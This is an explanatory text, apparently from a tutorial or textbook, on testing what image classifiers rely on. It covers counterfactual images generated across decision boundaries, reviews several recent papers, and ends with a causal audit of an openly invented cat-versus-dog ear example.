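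Suppose a network's margin of cat over dog is 2 − 4f − 0.2e, where f runs from 0 for the cat's fur colour to 1 for the dog's, and e is 0 for pointed ears and 1 for floppy ones. Along the path from cat to dog, the fur changes steadily and the ears flip at the halfway point. The margin is just above zero immediately before halfway and about −0.2 immediately after, so the label changes exactly when the ears do. But the fur accounts for 4.0 of the margin's total fall of 4.2. If the ears had stayed pointed throughout, the label would still have changed at the halfway point.

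A causal claim therefore needs pictures in which only the feature changes, and it helps to also have pictures in which everything except the feature changes.

### Linking a classifier to an image generator

In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) made the changes across a boundary visible by connecting a classifier's last hidden layer to an image generator. Their main classifier was a ResNet-50, and the generator was StyleGAN-XL, a pretrained network that turns a list of numbers called the style code into a picture of any ImageNet class.

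For each of several classes, they generated 5,000 pictures that the classifier labeled correctly and recorded their embeddings. They fitted a linear regression to predict a picture's style code from its embedding. To test the regression, they passed new generated pictures through the classifier, predicted a style code from each embedding, and generated a second picture from that code. The second picture closely resembled the first.

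To move an embedding towards another class, they searched for a shift that minimises

−s_target + 0.6·s_original − 10·c

where s_target and s_original are the logits of the two classes and c is the cosine similarity between the style codes predicted before and after the shift. The last term is meant to preserve the identity of the animal. The search stopped when the classifier gave the generated picture the target label, or after 2,000 steps. This tests an actual picture, whereas the logits of the shifted embedding would show only that the embedding had crossed the head's flat boundary. Because logits are linear in the last hidden layer, the first two terms always push in the direction w_target − 0.6·w_original. This direction is generally not perpendicular to the boundary, so the route may not be the shortest one.

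Wehrheim and colleagues also measured what changed in the pictures. They labeled nine parts, such as ears, eyes and legs, in five pictures per class, and trained a small network to find the same parts in other pictures. They then measured each part's area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle, which gave 45 numbers per picture.

Images on either side of the boundary looked alike, although the probability of the target class jumped between them. On a path from a pug to a chihuahua, the ears grew continuously and the brightness levelled off after the boundary. On a path from a border collie to a chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary. Two standard measures of overall difference from the original image changed smoothly throughout.

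The similar appearance is weak evidence about the classifier, because neighbouring pictures on any continuous route look alike if the steps are small enough. The jump in probability doesn't require a sudden visible change, since softmax can turn a gradual change in large logits into an abrupt change in probability. The pug's ears grew before, at and after the crossing, so their growth doesn't mark where the label changed. Ear size could plausibly influence the label, but these measurements don't test whether it does.

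In a second experiment, which comes closer to an intervention, Wehrheim and colleagues changed one number of an embedding at a time, generated a new picture, and classified it. Changing some of these numbers shifted the probability of the original class by more than 0.15 on average over 100 pictures. One of these changes altered colour or snout length and could change the predicted class. But the generator redraws the whole picture each time, so several features can change together.

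### Whether the generator supplies the change

The larger ears might come from the generator rather than the classifier. Suppose an embedding records fur brightness but not ear size, and the ears of generated dogs are 0.8 units larger for every unit of brightness. The regression learns this relationship, so moving the embedding one unit towards brighter fur also produces larger ears, although the classifier has no information about ears.

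Wehrheim and colleagues could answer in several ways. The regenerated pictures resemble the originals, which suggests that the embedding holds much of the information needed to draw them. The classifier itself assigns the new label to the final picture. The method also revealed relevant features when the generator and the classifier were trained on similar but different datasets.

None of these answers settles the question. In the fur example, the regeneration check would still largely succeed because ear size varies with fur brightness, and the final picture would get its new label because of the fur. Wehrheim and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only generated pictures, and they assume that many features the generator can produce are also relevant to the classifier. The objection is to this assumption. A direct test would be to enlarge only the ears and classify the result. The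 group's part-finding network could outline the area to edit.

Their results are also limited to closely related classes, and the method doesn't currently work for vision transformers.

### When a label change has no visible reason

A counterfactual image is a picture altered so that the classifier gives it a different label. It is useful as an explanation only if a person can see a meaningful difference from the original. If the difference is imperceptible, the image is an adversarial example.

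Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, moved embeddings straight across the head's boundary and trained a generator to draw the results. Let m be the margin of the original class over the target, and let w = w_original − w_target. The moved embedding is

z(k) = z − 2k·(m/‖w‖²)·w

The point reaches the boundary at k = 0.5 and its mirror image at k = 1, where the margin is −m. In the running example, (5, 1, 0) moves to (3, 3, 0) on the boundary and then to its mirror image, (1, 5, 0). The formula in the paper omits one division by ‖w‖, so it is correct only when ‖w‖ = 1.

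Chowdhury and colleagues inspected the first pictures past the boundary in seven examples. The handwritten digits had small, sensible changes to their lines. The pictures of clothing and blood cells were adversarial examples, except for a T-shirt that grew sleeves as it became a pullover. Clearer changes appeared farther from the boundary, so the boundary itself may be a poor place to look for a visible reason for the label change.

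They also found that a common training penalty, which keeps the new picture close to the original, led the generator to change the label by adding imperceptible noise. They replaced this penalty and checked the results by blurring each picture. About 99% of the first pictures past the boundary still had the target label after blurring, for digits, clothing and blood cells alike. But Chowdhury and colleagues had judged most of their own clothing and blood-cell examples to be adversarial, so keeping the target label after blurring doesn't show that a change is meaningful.

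### Counterfactuals for likely errors

Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, used counterfactuals to investigate images that a classifier had probably mislabeled. They trained a small second network, the prober, to predict from the classifier's last hidden layer whether the label was right. The prober requires true labels only during training.

| Images | Prober's accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting "right" |
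|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Clothing | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 79.6% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 84.6% | 83.9% |

The right-hand column is the classifier's own test accuracy. The prober clearly beat this baseline only on CIFAR-10, although its scores were better at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. The images it flagged tended to have lower top probabilities, and Joung and colleagues conclude that it detects the classifier's uncertainty. They do not compare it with the simpler method of flagging images whose top probability is low.

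For digits only, they then used an image generator to alter each flagged image until the prober's score for "right" rose. The classifier's accuracy on these images increased from 25% to 90%, and it correctly labeled 87% of those it had originally mislabeled. These percentages would fit a sample of only 20 images, with 13 of 15 errors corrected.

The altered digits show how an image could change to get a more confident and usually correct label. They don't show which part of the original caused the error, because the procedure can change several strokes at once. An analyst could test each changed stroke by restoring it separately and checking whether the error returns.

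### Tests with a known shortcut

The best test of a counterfactual method uses a classifier whose important features are already known. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, trained one network to classify the brightness of a small square. In the training images, the background's brightness correlated with the square's, and the network learned to rely on the background. They also used tissue images in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

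The SCE paper compares its method with three earlier ones. The feature score is how often a method changed the dominant feature, divided by how often that feature actually dominated, so it can exceed 100%.

| Method | Squares: label changed | Squares: feature score | Tissue: label changed | Tissue: feature score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7% | 56.5% | 12.8% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 0.0% | 93.0% | 2.1% |
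| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| SCE | 100.0% | 103.9% | 53.0% | 64.8% |

DiME changed the label of 93% of the tissue images but rarely changed the dominant feature. All four methods use a diffusion model to keep their images realistic, so a realistic image with a new label can still point to the wrong feature.

Bender and colleagues also checked whether each label change carried over to a second network, trained from different starting weights to imitate the first. This check catches alterations that work only on one particular set of weights. On faces with an added copyright tag, DiME changed 88.5% of the labels, but only 12.4% of those changes carried over.

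Checking whether an alteration transfers between networks can miss meaningless ones. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that SCE often painted masks and textures onto faces. They describe these as the kind of meaningless alteration that transfers between networks and scores highly on such checks.

Their newer method, DiDAE, starts from a list of directions in an encoder's embedding space. It moves an embedding along one direction, to the limit of the range found in validation images, and generates a picture from the result. The original classifier then labels the picture, and the encoder embeds it to check whether the intended component moved the right way. A flip counts as "verified" only if the label changed and the component passed this check.

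In one test, Bender and colleagues selected training images so that a water jet became a shortcut for telling fireboats from lifeboats. Moving along the water-jet direction in embedding space changed the label assigned by a linear approximation of the classifier 444 times. Of the generated pictures, 109 changed the real classifier's label, and 92 of these were verified flips. Another direction, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", produced 309 label changes in embedding space but only 4 verified flips. Counting only the changes in embedding space would have made it look nearly as important as the water jet.

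They then retrained the classifier with counterfactuals for the directions they judged to be shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on real images without a water jet, and from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. We would expect this pattern if the classifier had relied on the jet, but the retraining also covered two other directions, so we can't attribute the improvement to the jet alone.

A verified flip doesn't show that only one object changed. For a classifier of railway cars, one direction seemed to represent tracks, but moving along it often changed the whole scene. The check confirms only that a component of the embedding moved, so a person must still judge what that component represents.

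### Moving embeddings in different directions

An analyst can test a proposed direction by moving class A embeddings equal distances along μ_B − μ_A, along w_B − w_A and along random directions, then comparing the changes in output. The margin of B over A changes fastest along w_B − w_A, at a rate equal to that vector's length. Along any other direction, the rate is that length times the cosine of the angle between the direction and w_B − w_A.

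In the running example, w_B − w_A is (−1, 1, 0) and μ_B − μ_A is (−3, 2, 2). Starting from (5, 1, 0), moving along the weight difference raises the margin by 1.41 per unit and changes the label after 2.83 units. Moving along the centroid difference raises the margin by 1.21 per unit and changes the label after 3.30 units. The centroid difference works nearly as well, even though part of it lies in the head's null space.

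This success is almost guaranteed. Going from μ_A to μ_B changes the margin of B over A by

(w_B − w_A)·(μ_B − μ_A)

which is 5 in the example, from −3 to 2. The change is positive whenever the head assigns both centroids to their own classes. A long enough move along the centroid difference will then make B's logit overtake A's, although a third class may have a higher logit than both. The test therefore shows only that the centroid difference points partly in the direction that the head uses.

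Random directions are also a weak control. In a space of 1,280 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and w_B − w_A is typically about 0.03. Even a centroid difference at 70 degrees to w_B − w_A has a cosine of 0.34, about 12 times as large. A stronger control uses the differences between pairs of images from the same class, scaled to the same length, because real embeddings vary in those directions.

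Splitting the centroid difference is more informative:

(−3, 2, 2) = 2.5·(−1, 1, 0) + (−0.5, −0.5, 2)

Moving along the second part lowers the logits of A and B equally, so the margin doesn't change. But a picture generated from the moved embedding could still look different. An analyst who moves along the whole centroid difference may therefore explain the decision with features that the head doesn't use to choose between the two classes. Yadid and colleagues' null-space edits separate used from unused directions in a similar way.

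In the last hidden layer, the head's weights determine all these results before anyone runs the test. The test becomes a real experiment when the analyst changes the values in an earlier layer, or generates an image and passes it through the whole network.

Even the weight difference may not correspond to a single visual feature. Bender and colleagues found that moving straight across the boundary of a blond-hair classifier changed hair colour, makeup and apparent gender together. These attributes were correlated in the training data, so the classifier's direction combined them.

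### Controls for a coincidence

If a feature and a label change together on one path, the analyst should first repeat the search on image pairs chosen without looking at the results. Comparing the feature's change on one pair with the label's change on another estimates how often they would coincide by chance.

Using another kind of path tests whether the coincidence depends on how the analyst made the intermediate pictures. If ears and labels change together with one generator but not with another, the way the first generator draws ears is a likely cause.

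An untrained network tends to give almost every image the same label. After correcting this, the analyst can use the network to measure how much of the pattern comes from the images alone. A second training run shows whether the crossing stays near the feature change.

The most demanding control is to test whether a rule written from one set of pairs, such as "the label changes when the ears are halfway between the two shapes", predicts the crossings on pairs made from new photographs. Its predictions should be more accurate than both always guessing the average crossing from the first set and applying the t* formula to the endpoint logits. A rule that passes may still work only because the ears change together with some other feature, so a causal claim also requires editing the ears alone.

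### Auditing a claim about ears

The claim that "the network switches from cat to dog when the ears change" is an invented example, and all the results below are invented too. The claim rests on one generated path of 101 pictures. The label changes between t = 0.52 and t = 0.53, and the ears go from pointed to floppy between t = 0.50 and t = 0.55.

The output claim passes its checks. The generator's versions of the two photographs keep their original labels, no third class appears, and doubling the number of pictures reveals no further crossings. The resemblance claim fails at this point because the embedding is still closer to the cat centroid when the label becomes "dog". The centroid rule doesn't switch until t = 0.58.

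The controls weaken the link with the ears:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 other pairs | Ears and label change within 0.05 of each other on 38 pairs, against 33 expected by chance |
| Pixel path between the same photographs | The label changes at 0.47, while both sets of ears are partly visible |
| Untrained network, same 100 pairs | Ears and label change within 0.05 of each other on 31 pairs |
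| Second training run, original path | The label changes at 0.61, after the ears have finished changing |
| Pairs of new photographs | The ears predict the crossing with an average error of 0.11, against 0.12 for guessing the average and 0.08 for the t* formula |

The analyst then swaps the ears between the two original photographs and records the margin of cat over dog:

| | Cat's ears | Dog's ears |
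|---|---|---|
| Rest of the cat photograph | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Rest of the dog photograph | −3.1 | −4.0 |

The margin falls by 9.0 between the original photographs. Changing only the ears lowers it by 1.2 in the cat photograph and 0.9 in the dog photograph, or 10% to 13% of the total, and neither swap changes the label. Putting dog's ears on the generated picture at t = 0.52 changes its label, but its margin was only 0.1, so any alteration that lowered it by more than that would have done the same.

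Finally, the analyst edits 50 other cat photographs. Dog's ears lower the margin by 1.1 on average and change three labels. Another cat's ears, inserted in the same way, lower it by 0.2 and change none, so traces of the editing probably don't explain most of the effect. The second training run gives similar averages of 0.9 and 0.2. The evidence permits this wording:

On one generated path between a cat and a dog, the network's label changed while the ears were changing shape. On other pairs, the two changes coincided only slightly more often than expected by chance. In 50 cat photographs, substituting a dog's ears reduced the cat score's margin over the dog score by 1.1 on average and changed three labels. Substituting another cat's ears reduced the margin by 0.2. Ear shape influences this network's choice between cat and dog, but changing the ears alone seldom changes the label.
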